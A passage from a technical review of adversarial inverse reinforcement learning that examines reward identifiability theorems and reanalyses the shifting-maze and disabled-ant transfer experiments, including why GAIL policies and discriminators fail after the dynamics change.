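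Later work has repeated the theorem without fixing it. *f-IRL* (2020), which learns a reward by matching the states the expert visits, restates Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 to argue that its rewards are disentangled, and refers to Fu and colleagues for the proofs. Gleave and Toyer restate the result for deterministic dynamics only.

### Why Theorem 5.2 is too strong

According to Theorem 5.2, a reward r′(s, a, s′) that is disentangled for all dynamics can depend only on the current state. Reward shaping on the actual next state is a counterexample, because it makes the reward depend on s′ but preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics. Fu and colleagues cite this property of shaping earlier in the same paper.

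The proof is meant to show that every reward depending on a or s′ fails under some dynamics. It examines only one such reward, the state-action version from the three-state loop, so it does not show that the others fail.

A weaker statement is true. If the true reward depends only on the state, and the learned reward r′ does not depend on the next state, then r′ can be disentangled for all dynamics only if it also ignores the action. To prove this, take dynamics in which every action in a given state leads to the same next state. The true reward then makes the agent indifferent between actions, so r′ must do the same, which requires r′(s, a) to have the same value for every a. This result is enough to justify removing the action from g in AIRL.

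### The exact condition for a single environment

Cao and colleagues answer this question for state-only rewards in environments with finitely many states. They note that Fu and colleagues do not specify exactly what role the choice of actions plays in decomposability, and that the condition is insufficient on some readings. Their simplest example is an environment with one action that can lead to any state. All states are linked, but the expert's behavior reveals nothing about the reward because the expert has no choices to make.

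Their own condition follows from the equation in the proof of Theorem 5.1. Two state-only rewards can share a policy only if they differ by a potential f whose expected next value does not depend on the action. The expert's policy therefore determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the constant functions are the only functions f for which

E[f(s′) | s, a] = E[f(s′) | s, a₀] for every s and a

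where a₀ is any fixed action. In the coin-flip world every function satisfies this equation. In the gambling world f = (1, 0, −1) does, because its average over states 1 and 3 equals its value in state 2.

If the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states, a corollary guarantees that the reward is identifiable exactly when the dynamics are decomposable, meaning that all states are linked. In the second case, weighted combinations of the actions, possibly with negative weights, isolate each next state, so the deterministic argument still applies. The gambling world has two actions and three possible next states, so the corollary does not cover it.

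Cao and colleagues also give a way to check the state-only assumption. A state-only reward explains a given policy only if some value function v satisfies

log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s) = γ( E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, a₀] )

for all states and actions. These are usually many more equations than unknowns, so an arbitrary policy will generally have no state-only explanation. Where the equations have no solution, they suggest a least-squares fit, which gives a reward that depends on the action as little as possible in that sense.

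Recovering an identifiable reward can still take a lot of data. Suppose the coin in the two-state world is slightly biased, so that one action leads to state 1 with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.49. The condition now holds and the reward is identifiable. But an expert with the reward in state 1 chooses the first action about 50.45% of the time, and an expert with the reward in state 2 chooses it about 49.55% of the time. The expected deviation from an even split reaches two standard errors only after roughly 50,000 observed decisions. Cao and colleagues make the general point in terms of conditioning, noting that when the linear system is close to having extra solutions, small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward.

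Kim and colleagues reach a different condition because they study an expert with a known, finite number of steps. For deterministic dynamics with a single starting state, they prove that the expert's behavior determines the total reward of every trajectory up to a constant. If the agent can get from any state and action to any other, and the horizon is long enough, the individual rewards are identifiable from these totals exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle in the environment. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough to meet this condition, so Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stand still.

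Their result even covers rewards that depend on the action, which seems to conflict with the n free values in Cao and colleagues' general formula. The difference arises because an expert that knows how many steps remain changes its policy as the deadline approaches, and these changes carry information about the value function. AIRL cannot use this information because it works with a policy that does not change over time. In an example from Cao and colleagues, state A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The cycles have lengths 2 and 3, and a horizon of seven steps is enough to identify the reward. Without a deadline, the reward is not identifiable. B always leads to A, and A is reached only from B, so adding c to the reward of B and subtracting c/γ from that of A does not affect behavior.

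Kim and colleagues left random dynamics open. Cao and colleagues extended the finite-horizon result to them, again on the assumption of enough independent actions.

Work from 2026 has kept to the narrower version of AIRL's guarantee. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that AIRL disentangles the reward for deterministic, decomposable dynamics, and adds a "completeness" condition on the transition probabilities for random ones. Without it, the shaping ambiguity remains. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports another route from van der Laan and colleagues. If someone knows a policy μ whose expected reward is zero in every state, the expert's behavior identifies the reward exactly, without even a leftover constant. Averaging Cao and colleagues' general formula over μ shows why:

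v(s) = γE_μ[v(s′)] − Σ_a μ(a | s) log π_E(a | s)

For γ below 1, this equation has exactly one solution v, and v determines the reward. The reward may depend on actions, and the states need not be linked, but someone must know such a policy in advance, for instance because doing nothing earns zero reward.

### The rank condition

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose to replace decomposability with a condition on a single matrix. Let P be the transition matrix of the source environment under the expert's policy, so that each entry is the probability of going from one state to another, averaged over the expert's actions. With n states and identity matrix I, their condition is

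rank(P − I) = n − 1

The rank can never be n, because each row of P sums to 1, so P − I sends every constant function to zero. The condition requires that P − I send only constant functions to zero.

The coin-flip world meets this condition. Every entry of P is 1/2, so P − I has rows (−1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2) and rank 1, which is n − 1. Yet the reward is not identifiable there.

The error in the proof is easy to locate. Zhang and colleagues write b(s) for the difference between the learned and the true reward and f for the potential, and average the equation from Theorem 5.1 over the expert's actions:

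(γP − I) f = b

The proof needs to show that b is constant. Instead, it solves the system with b replaced by 0, finds that the solutions approach constant functions as γ approaches 1, and concludes that f and hence b are constant. Setting b to 0 assumes that the learned reward already equals the true one. For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I is invertible, so every b, constant or not, has exactly one matching f. The averaged system therefore places no restriction on b. Averaging discards the useful requirement that the equation hold separately for each action.

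Zhang and colleagues also offer a matrix that satisfies decomposability but not their own condition:

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the three states follows state 2 with probability 1/3, so they are all linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL cannot extract a disentangled reward here. The reward is indeed not identifiable if the transitions out of state 2 are random and the expert's actions have no effect. But if state 2 has three deterministic actions and the expert picks each one a third of the time, Theorem C.1 applies and the reward is identifiable. P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can determine whether the reward is identifiable.

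The next table compares the two conditions with the exact one. Its last row is the case with three deterministic actions.

| World | All states linked | rank(P − I) = n − 1 | State-only reward identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay or switch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three-state loop | No | Yes | No |
| Coin flip | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe or gamble | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues' matrix | Yes | No | Yes |

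Decomposability gives the wrong answer in the two random worlds. The rank condition is right only in the first row.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the rank condition when the dynamics are unknown, but consider it very feasible in practice. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) try to support this with random matrix theory. They call the condition necessary and sufficient, relying on the same step with b set to zero. They treat the unknown P as random, with each row drawn uniformly from all probability distributions over next states. As the number of states n grows, P − I has one singular value equal to 0 and all the others within a distance of order n^(−1/4) from 1. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches different directions, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank.) Simulations with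 900 and 2,500 states agree with this. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also extend the argument to a limited number of obstacles, and in a simulated maze the singular values moved further from 1 as the barrier grew wider.

The analysis addresses the wrong condition, though its mathematics may well be right. The model is also unlike mazes and robots, because a matrix drawn this way lets the agent move from any state to any other in one step. A classical theorem on positive matrices already gives rank n − 1 for such a matrix, so the new result adds only that the other singular values stay well away from zero. The paper infers that poor transfer must come from the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL, not from AIRL's design. The algorithm may matter a good deal, but the rank argument does not show that the design is sound.

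### The random test problems

Fu and colleagues come closest to checking the theory experimentally in a test on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where g and h are tables, not neural networks. Only the state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward in this test.

The transition matrices were drawn at random, which would ordinarily make the dynamics stochastic. If they were stochastic, Theorem C.1 does not cover this test, but Cao and colleagues' condition explains why the reward was identifiable. The difference between two randomly drawn 16 × 16 transition matrices almost always maps only constant functions to zero, so two of the four actions would have been enough. The test is an easy case because random draws almost never produce the coincidences that prevent identification in the coin-flip and gambling worlds. Fu and colleagues show the recovered rewards as images and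 do not report a numerical error.

### Whether simulated robots meet the condition

Fu and colleagues write that all the environments in their experiments satisfy decomposability, but they give no proof. Gleave and Toyer call decomposability a strong and counterintuitive requirement. They consider it unknown whether the requirement holds for tasks in Atari games or in MuJoCo, the physics engine used to simulate the ant.

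A simple physical example gives reason for doubt. Take a puck with position x and velocity v. At each step the agent's force changes the velocity to v′, and the puck then moves to x′ = x + v′Δt, where Δt is the length of the step. Whatever the force, x′ − v′Δt equals x, the puck's previous position. Two states can share a predecessor only if they imply the same previous position, so most pairs of states are not linked, and any function of the previous position is a potential that the demonstrations cannot reveal. Using the previous position itself as the potential, for instance, adds the term

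vΔt − (1 − γ)x

to the reward. This is a bonus for forward speed with a small penalty for being far forward, and it depends only on the state. AIRL's state-only restriction cannot exclude it.

In this case, the ambiguity causes trouble only if the new dynamics break the relation between the puck's velocity and position. If the designer weakens the motor or puts a wall in the puck's path, the previous position can still be computed from the state, so the extra term remains a proper shaping term and the optimal policy stays correct. Decomposability is a condition for transfer to all possible dynamics, so transfer to an environment with a moved wall or a disabled leg may not require it.

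## What did the shifting-maze and disabled-ant experiments find?

In both tests, AIRL learned a reward in the original environment that could train a working policy in the changed one, but only when the reward depended on the state alone. The new policy scored almost as well as one trained on the true reward in the maze, and about 41% as well on the disabled ant. No other method Fu and colleagues tried came close in either test. However, they reported averages over five runs without a measure of spread, and the ant's goal may have been unusually easy for the learned reward to express.

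### The two tasks

In the shifting-maze task, a point mass must get past a wall in a two-dimensional maze to reach a goal. It has to pass the wall on the left in the source environment and on the right in the target environment, where the wall has moved. The goal stays where it was, so the true reward is the same, but an agent that repeats its old route runs into the wall.

Fu and colleagues do not write out the true reward for either task, but later papers that use the tasks describe both. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, adapted the tasks for a learner that must infer a new goal from a single demonstration. Their maze reward is the negative distance to the goal, with a penalty for moving too fast. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that the maze's true reward depends on both the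 current state and the action. The maze therefore technically violates Theorem C.1's assumption that the true reward depends only on the state, although the distance to the goal does depend only on the state.

The ant has a torso and four legs, each with a motor at the hip and another at the ankle. In the source environment, it learns to run forward. For the target environment, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two front legs, so the ant had to change its gait considerably to move forward.

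*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) uses the same environments and describes them in more detail. The gear ratio, which converts an action into torque on a joint, is 1 for the disabled joints and 150 for the others, so the same command produces 1/150 of the torque at a disabled joint. The motors there are nearly useless, but the joints aren't locked, so the disabled legs can still bend and bear weight. The two working legs are also larger than before.

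The action has the same eight components before and after the change, one for each motor, so the old policy can run on the new body without modification. It will keep sending commands to the disabled legs, but those commands will have almost no effect.

### What carries over to the target environment

Fu and colleagues trained an expert with TRPO on the true reward and recorded its behavior. They hid the true reward and ran each imitation method on the recordings in the source environment. *inverse rl*, an adaptation of the released code by Qureshi, Boots and Yip, divides the ant experiment in the same way, with separate scripts to collect expert data, run inverse reinforcement learning and transfer the result to the disabled ant.

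The methods differ in what they take to the target environment:

| Method | Carried over from the source | Trained in the target |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL and GAN-GCL | Learned reward | New policy, on the learned reward |
| GAIL, policy transfer | Policy | Nothing |
| Ground-truth run | Nothing | New policy, on the true reward |

The comparison between AIRL and GAIL is uneven because AIRL trains a new policy in the target environment, while GAIL's policy is used there without retraining. Fu and colleagues did not retrain a policy on GAIL's discriminator because, at its optimum, a GAIL discriminator gives the same output everywhere. The comparison between the two versions of AIRL is fairer because both retrain a policy and only the inputs to the reward differ.

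### The scores

Fu and colleagues report these mean scores over five runs, where higher is better:

| Method | Reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy transfer | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Ground-truth run | True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

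AIRL succeeds on both tasks only when the action is removed from its reward. The same change makes almost no difference to GAN-GCL, and Fu and colleagues attribute this to GAN-GCL's poor performance even in the original environment. Restricting the reward can help only if the method first learns something useful in that environment.

In the maze, the scores are negative, so dividing one by another would mean little. We can instead set 0% at the copied GAIL policy's score and 100% at the ground-truth run's. AIRL's state-only reward then reaches

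(29.9 − 8.82) / (29.9 − 8.45) ≈ 98%

On the ant, the learned reward led to a score of 130.3, about 41% of the 315.5 reached with the true reward. This percentage counts a score of zero as 0%, although all the failed methods scored below zero. On the scale used for the maze, where the copied policy is at 0%, the ant reaches about 51%. On both scales, the learned reward is clearly useful but worse than the true one, at least for training with TRPO. The paper's claim of "optimal or near-optimal behavior" fits the maze result but overstates the ant result.

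The ground-truth run also shows only how far TRPO got on the true reward, not the best a disabled ant can do. Yu and colleagues got a similar score, 331, with TRPO on their version, but Arnob reports 1,089 on the disabled ant with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also learns from stored older data. If the runs are otherwise comparable, AIRL's 130.3 is only about 12% of SAC's score. The maze result is less affected, since SAC scored about −7.3 there, not far above AIRL's −8.82.

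### What five runs can tell us

Without a standard deviation or the individual scores, it is hard to say how reliable the ant result is. A mean of 130.3 could come from five ants that all crawl at a moderate pace. It could also come from two that match the ground-truth run at 315.5 and three that score about 7 and hardly get anywhere:

(2 × 315.5 + 3 × 6.8) / 5 ≈ 130.3

The first case would suggest a reward that is somewhat wrong, or one that is reliably hard to optimize. The second would suggest a reward that is sometimes right, or a training procedure that often gets stuck. The two cases need different remedies, and we can't tell from the mean which is closer to the truth. For the maze, however, Fu and colleagues write that the state-only version reached the goal "consistently".

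It is also unclear whether the five runs are five separately learned rewards, each with a new policy, or five policies trained on one learned reward. Only the first design would measure how reliably AIRL finds a transferable reward.

The 0.37 gap between AIRL and the ground-truth run in the maze may well be noise. The gap on the ant is much larger, at 185. Yu and colleagues' ground-truth runs on their disabled ant had a standard deviation of about 18, so chance would not explain this gap if Fu and colleagues' runs varied by a similar amount. But policies trained on a learned reward may vary more than policies trained on the true one.

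The scores also do not separate a bad reward from a policy that has not finished training. Training a new policy on the learned reward in the source environment, where the dynamics have not changed, would be a useful check. If that policy also did badly, the change in dynamics could not be the whole explanation. Fu and colleagues do not report this check. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) later included it for the maze, and the new policy did badly even in the source environment.

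The imitation benchmark on which GAN-GCL did poorly gives a partial substitute. It measures the policy that trains alongside the discriminator in the source environment:

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 1,358.7 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | 1,238.6 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 1,089.3 | 891.9 |
| Expert | 1,537.9 | 1,811.2 |
| Random policy | −108.1 | −988.4 |

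Restricting AIRL to a state-only reward lowers its score by about 12% on the intact ant and by more than half on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The version that transfers is therefore worse at imitation, and even on the intact ant it scores well below the expert. This weakness may also account for some of the shortfall after transfer. The benchmark can't confirm that, because a policy that trains alongside the discriminator gets a changing signal that includes the shaping term, while the transferred policy gets only the final g.

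### The new gait

The change in the ant's movement is in some ways better evidence than its score. According to Fu and colleagues, the intact ant runs sideways under the expert policy. After retraining on AIRL's state-only reward, the disabled ant turns to face the direction of travel, then crawls with its two hind legs. On the project page, Fu, Luo and Levine instead write that the ant has to "turn around and crawl backwards". The descriptions differ on which end goes first, but in both the ant turns before it crawls.

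No demonstration contained this gait, so the retrained policy must have found it by trial and error. Something in the reward must have favored moving in the right direction, because a reward that mainly scored how closely the legs followed the expert's movements would have given the ant little reason to turn around and crawl.

*f-IRL*, which reused the released ant code with a different learning method, shows the disabled legs supporting the ant as it crawls forward. This fits the change to the gear ratio, which removes the legs' power but leaves them attached.

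### The training settings

Fu and colleagues list most of their settings in an appendix:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Policy training, all methods | TRPO |
| Steps per policy update on the ant | 10,000 |
| Policy | Two-layer network with 32 units, Gaussian output |
| AIRL reward g | Linear function |
| AIRL shaping term h | Two-layer network |
| Discriminator of GAIL and GAN-GCL | Two-layer network with 32 units |
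| Entropy weight, maze | 1.0 |
| Entropy weight, ant | 0.1 |
| Policy samples for the discriminator, AIRL and GAN-GCL | Current iteration and previous 20 |

They do not say how many demonstrations the transfer experiments used, how long an episode was, or how much retraining was done in the target environment.

In the earlier sections, the entropy bonus has a weight of 1. With a weight of α, the expert's log probability is the advantage divided by α, so a perfectly fitted reward would be the true reward divided by α, or ten times the true reward at α = 0.1. This scaling doesn't change which behavior is best, but a policy retrained on the larger reward with the same weight of 0.1 would act less randomly than the expert.

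The choice of a linear g matters more. A linear reward multiplies each observed quantity by a fixed weight and adds the results. GAN-GCL's discriminator is a neural network, which can learn far more complicated functions. The two methods therefore differ in whether they compare single steps or whole trajectories, and in how simple their rewards have to be. The scores do not show how much each difference contributed.

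The state-action version of AIRL failed on the ant. If it also used a linear g, its reward could not have reproduced log π_E(a | s), the reward that simply copies the expert. Adding the action to a linear reward adds only eight weights, one for each motor, so the reward can favor pushing a joint in one direction but cannot make the best push depend on the ant's posture. The reward may still have encoded some of the original ant's dynamics. A motor command changes the joint's velocity, so rewarding the command partly rewards the change in velocity it caused in the original ant. On the disabled ant, a command to a disabled joint earns the same reward but hardly moves the leg.

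Fu and colleagues describe a linear g as their choice for continuous control in general, but they don't say what the agent observes in the maze, so it isn't clear how g represented the goal there. A linear function of the mass's two coordinates slopes upward in one direction and has no peak, so it can't mark a goal in the middle of the maze. It could lead the mass to a goal beside an outer wall, where the wall would stop it from going too far. Fu and colleagues plot the learned reward over the maze and remark that it has little shaping. A heavily shaped reward would have favored positions along the old route past the left end of the wall, which is a dead end in the target environment.

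### How the grid search may have affected the result

Fu and colleagues selected their hyperparameters with a grid search, which tries many combinations of settings and keeps the one that does best on some measure. They do not say which measure they used. The target environment remained a fair test if they used imitation performance in the source environment, but if they used the true return in the target environment, they chose the settings partly for their success on the test they reported.

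The difference matters in practice because someone who needs to learn a reward does not have the true one, and may not have access to the target environment while learning. They could not choose settings based on the score after transfer.

Reporting the best of many noisy scores also overstates performance on average. If someone tries 20 equally good settings, each with normally distributed noise in its mean score, the highest score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true value. Fresh runs with the chosen settings would remove this bias, but Fu and colleagues do not say whether the five reported runs were new. They also do not report how many combinations they tried, or whether they searched equally thoroughly for every method.

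Selection alone is unlikely to explain the results. AIRL's state-only reward beat the alternatives by more than 20 points in the maze and by more than 170 on the ant, and the ant visibly changed its gait. The search could more easily have affected how often training succeeds, or how well the same settings would work on a new task.

### How hard is the ant's reward to learn?

Yu and colleagues describe the ant's true reward as moving as far as possible without flipping over. *f-IRL* describes the ant in the released code as a slightly modified version of the standard one in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks. The standard ant's reward consists mainly of forward speed, a bonus for staying in a healthy posture and a penalty for large actions.

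The standard ant's observations include its forward speed. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the environment, documents 27 basic observations. Thirteen describe the torso's height, its orientation and the angles of the eight joints. The other 14 are velocities, including the torso's forward velocity. An optional setting adds 84 measurements of contact forces.

If Fu and colleagues' modified ant kept forward velocity among its observations, a linear state-only reward could express most of the goal by giving forward velocity a positive weight and everything else a weight of zero. AIRL would not have to learn what "forward" means from joint angles or images, because one of its inputs would already measure progress toward the goal.

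The standard ant actually pays for the distance covered during a step, which is closer to the velocity in the next state than in the current one. This hardly matters. Writing v for forward velocity and taking Φ(s) = v(s)/γ as the potential, we get

v(s′) = v(s)/γ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A reward for the next state's velocity is therefore a shaped version of a reward for the current state's velocity, so both rewards have the same optimal policy on the disabled ant too.

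The standard ant also leaves the torso's horizontal position out of the observations, which makes AIRL's task easier in a less obvious way. Let x be the forward position and Δt the length of a step. The reward for forward progress is then (x′ − x)/Δt. With the potential Φ = x/Δt,

(x′ − x)/Δt = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + (1 − γ)x′/Δt

The first two terms on the right are pure shaping, so if x were an input to h, h could represent almost all of the ant's reward. g would then contain only a small reward for being far forward, equal to 0.01 × x′/Δt at γ = 0.99, which would be a weak signal for training a new policy. When x is hidden, h cannot represent those terms, so g has to represent the reward for speed.

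A linear g can also capture only a crude version of the old value function, because the value of a running ant's state depends on how its joint angles, velocities and contact with the ground combine over the next few strides. A weighted sum of observations can't represent most of that, so it has to go into h, a neural network that Fu and colleagues discard before transfer. The linear form also helps when the disabled ant reaches postures that no demonstration contained. A linear function with a positive weight on forward velocity still rewards speed in those postures, whereas a neural network could assign them almost any reward.

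The true reward is still not exactly linear or state-only. A weighted sum cannot represent a penalty that applies only once the ant has flipped over, and a state-only reward cannot penalize large actions. If the modified ant kept the penalty for large actions, the retrained policy would have had no reason to avoid them, even though each one would have lowered its score. This could explain part of the gap between 130.3 and 315.5.

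To measure how much of the ant result depends on g receiving forward velocity as an input, one could train a policy in the target environment with forward velocity as its only reward, or rerun AIRL with that input removed. Fu and colleagues report neither experiment.

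## Why did GAIL and copied policies fail in the changed environments?

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) failed on both tasks because Fu and colleagues ran its old policy in the changed environments without retraining, and the actions it had learned no longer worked. They didn't test its discriminator as a reward because a perfectly trained one gives the same output everywhere. Later experiments suggest that GAIL discriminators do make poor rewards in practice, but mainly because each one fits the latest policy and is inaccurate on earlier ones. The gap between AIRL and GAIL still reflects both AIRL's learned reward and its extra training in the target environment.

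### What GAIL's discriminator learns

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to infer a reward when the goal is only to imitate an expert, since doing so is slow and does not directly tell the learner how to act. GAIL skips that step and trains a policy to match the expert's occupancy measure, which records how often the expert takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. In a fixed environment, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's measure has also matched the expert's policy.

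Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round.) GAIL looks for the policy π and discriminator D that solve

min over π, max over D: E_expert[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and λ is the weight of the entropy bonus. If the expert produces a pair (s, a) at rate ρ_E and the learner at rate ρ_π, that pair contributes ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives the same best discriminator as for AIRL:

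D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / ( ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a) )

For a pair that the expert produces three times as often as the learner, D is 0.75. With this D, the first two terms of the objective equal the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. This divergence is zero only when the measures are the same.

The policy trains on −log(1 − D), which is high wherever the discriminator D classifies the learner's behavior as the expert's. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this a "reward-like signal". Once the learner matches the expert (ρ_E = ρ_π), D is 0.5 for every state-action pair they produce, so the signal is log 2 ≈ 0.69 at every step. A constant reward does not favor any behavior over another, except that it favors longer episodes when their length can vary. Training does not determine D in states that neither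 the expert nor the learner visits, and a disabled ant may spend most of its time in such states.

AIRL's discriminator also outputs 0.5 at its optimum, so that output alone does not show that a method has failed to learn a reward. AIRL's formula contains the policy's known probability π(a | s), so the learned function f must equal log π_E(a | s) for the output to be 0.5 when the policy matches the expert. GAIL's network has no such term and represents only the difference between expert and learner, so it encodes no reward once the two match.

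### The effect of the entropy bonus

The argument for 0.5 needs a correction when λ, the weight on the entropy bonus, is above zero. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) proved that GAIL then cannot settle at the point where the policy equals the expert's and D is 0.5. At that point the discriminator's signal is constant, so the bonus pushes the policy toward more random behavior. Without the bonus, the point can be an equilibrium. Ho and Ermon used no entropy bonus except on one task, but Fu and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 on the ant and 1.0 in the maze for all their methods.

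A single choice between two actions shows the size of the effect. Suppose the expert takes the first action 80% of the time. Solving for the point where neither the discriminator nor the policy can improve gives:

| Entropy weight λ | Learner takes the first action | D, first action | D, second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 61% | 0.57 | 0.34 |

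A converged discriminator can therefore still rank actions, but its ranking helps little with transfer. In this example, −log(1 − D) equals λ log π(a) plus a constant, so the reward is a scaled copy of the learner's log policy, and training on it would only reproduce the old policy. In problems with more than one step, Cao and colleagues' formula for all rewards that fit a policy adds terms in a free function v of the state, and GAIL's objective does not select the v that would give the true reward.

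### Retraining on a frozen discriminator

In practice, discriminators rarely reach equilibrium. Luo, Pearce and colleagues describe GAIL's training curves as oscillating, and a discriminator trained on limited demonstrations can usually still find some difference between the expert's data and the learner's. Its output therefore varies between states and actions, and someone could freeze the network and use it as a reward.

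In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) tested what such a network has learned. They trained GAIL on Half-Cheetah and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a policy on the true reward and kept its data from every stage of training, from clumsy to skilled. They then scored all of this data with each saved discriminator. The early discriminators were good at recognizing clumsy behavior as non-expert, but the late ones no longer were and gave it a higher reward than skilled behavior.

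This fits the forgetting that Fu and colleagues had described. By the end of training, the learner is nearly as good as the expert, so the discriminator mainly learns to detect small differences between two skilled runners. A new policy starts out unskilled, which is the kind of behavior the final discriminator judges least reliably.

Luo, Cao and Yu froze the rewards from several methods and used them to train new policies in altered versions of four simulated robots. Before each episode, they set gravity to one of 20 values between about 0.5 and 1.8 times normal. Policies trained on the final GAIL discriminator failed to learn the tasks and did worse than the original GAIL policy did without retraining. Policies trained on rewards from either version of AIRL also failed, although these experiments used a neural network for AIRL's reward g, whereas Fu and colleagues used a linear function.

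They also measured how often a policy update changed the learned return and the true return in the same direction. If the learned reward were unrelated to the true reward, this should happen about half the time.

| Frozen reward | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, trained on all stored policy data | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
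| AIRL, state-action reward | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the ant, GAIL's final discriminator pointed the wrong way in about three of every four updates. Training the discriminator on data from earlier policies as well helped on three of the four robots, as one would expect if forgetting is part of the problem.

Changed gravity was only one cause of the failure. Even in the original environments, policies retrained on GAIL's final discriminator did worse than the expert, although the policies trained alongside it had roughly matched the expert. When Luo, Cao and Yu averaged many discriminators saved during training, a new policy could learn Half-Cheetah under normal gravity but learned nothing under changed gravity. The discriminator's forgetting and its dependence on the old dynamics therefore look like separate faults, since averaging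 addressed only the forgetting.

*f-IRL* states more broadly that no reward from converged adversarial imitation can train a policy from scratch. In its Half-Cheetah test, a policy trained on AIRL's reward earned −0.03 times the expert's return. But AIRL's original policy had reached only 0.19 times the expert's return during imitation, so there may have been no good reward to reuse. The statement is too strong for AIRL in any case. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used frozen AIRL rewards to train new policies for a simulated robot arm to reach a target, and 96% of attempts succeeded when the targets came from the same region as in the demonstrations.

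### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Running an old policy unchanged tests whether the old actions still work. Retraining on a frozen discriminator tests whether the classifier's output can guide a new policy, and retraining on AIRL's g tests the reward that AIRL was designed to extract. Fu and colleagues report results for GAIL and AIRL on different tests:

| Test in the changed environment | GAIL | AIRL |
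|---|---|---|
| Run the old policy unchanged | Reported | Not reported |
| Train a new policy on the discriminator's output | Not reported | Not reported |
| Train a new policy on g | GAIL has no g | Reported |
| Fine-tune the old policy | Not reported | Not reported |

No row has a result for both methods. Fu and colleagues write that their experiments illustrate that GAIL cannot re-optimize its reward after the environment changes, but the experiments show only that GAIL's old policy fails.

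That failure is unsurprising. GAIL matches the expert's occupancy measure under the original dynamics, and the same policy produces a different one when the dynamics change. In the maze it runs into the moved wall. On the ant, the weak response of the disabled legs soon puts the body into positions for which the policy never learned a useful action. AIRL's own old policy would probably have failed for the same reasons. (*f-IRL* lists −29.9 as the score of GAIL's policy on the disabled ant, but that is Fu and colleagues' maze score. The ant score is −58.8.)

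AIRL's new policy, by contrast, was trained on the disabled ant. That training alone does not explain its success, because policies trained there with AIRL's state-action reward failed. Still, the comparison with GAIL cannot show how much of the 189-point gap on the ant comes from a better reward and how much from training on the disabled ant.

Szot and colleagues' robot-arm experiment separates these effects, although it changes the targets and not the dynamics. The demonstrations covered targets in a cube with sides of 0.2 meters, and the tests used larger cubes. These are the success rates:

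| Side of the target cube | New policy on AIRL's reward | AIRL's old policy | GAIL's old policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 96% | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| 0.40 m | 94% | 57% | 58% | 56% |
| 0.55 m | 34% | 38% | 37% | 35% |

The three old policies perform almost equally well in every row, so AIRL's policy transfers no better than GAIL's. In the 0.40-meter cube, which has eight times the volume of the original, retraining on AIRL's reward raises success from 57% to 94%. The advantage disappears in the largest cube, where Szot and colleagues find that AIRL's reward no longer guides the arm well.

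Training time can matter as much as the reward. In a simpler task where a point moves toward a goal, Szot and colleagues trained new policies on a frozen AIRL reward from unfamiliar starting positions. After 5 million steps, the point ended an average distance of 0.53 from the goal, with wide variation between runs. After 15 million steps, the distance was 0.08, the same as in the original setting. The reward was high along the demonstrated paths and low elsewhere, so new policies needed a long time to find those paths.

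### Policies from behavioral cloning

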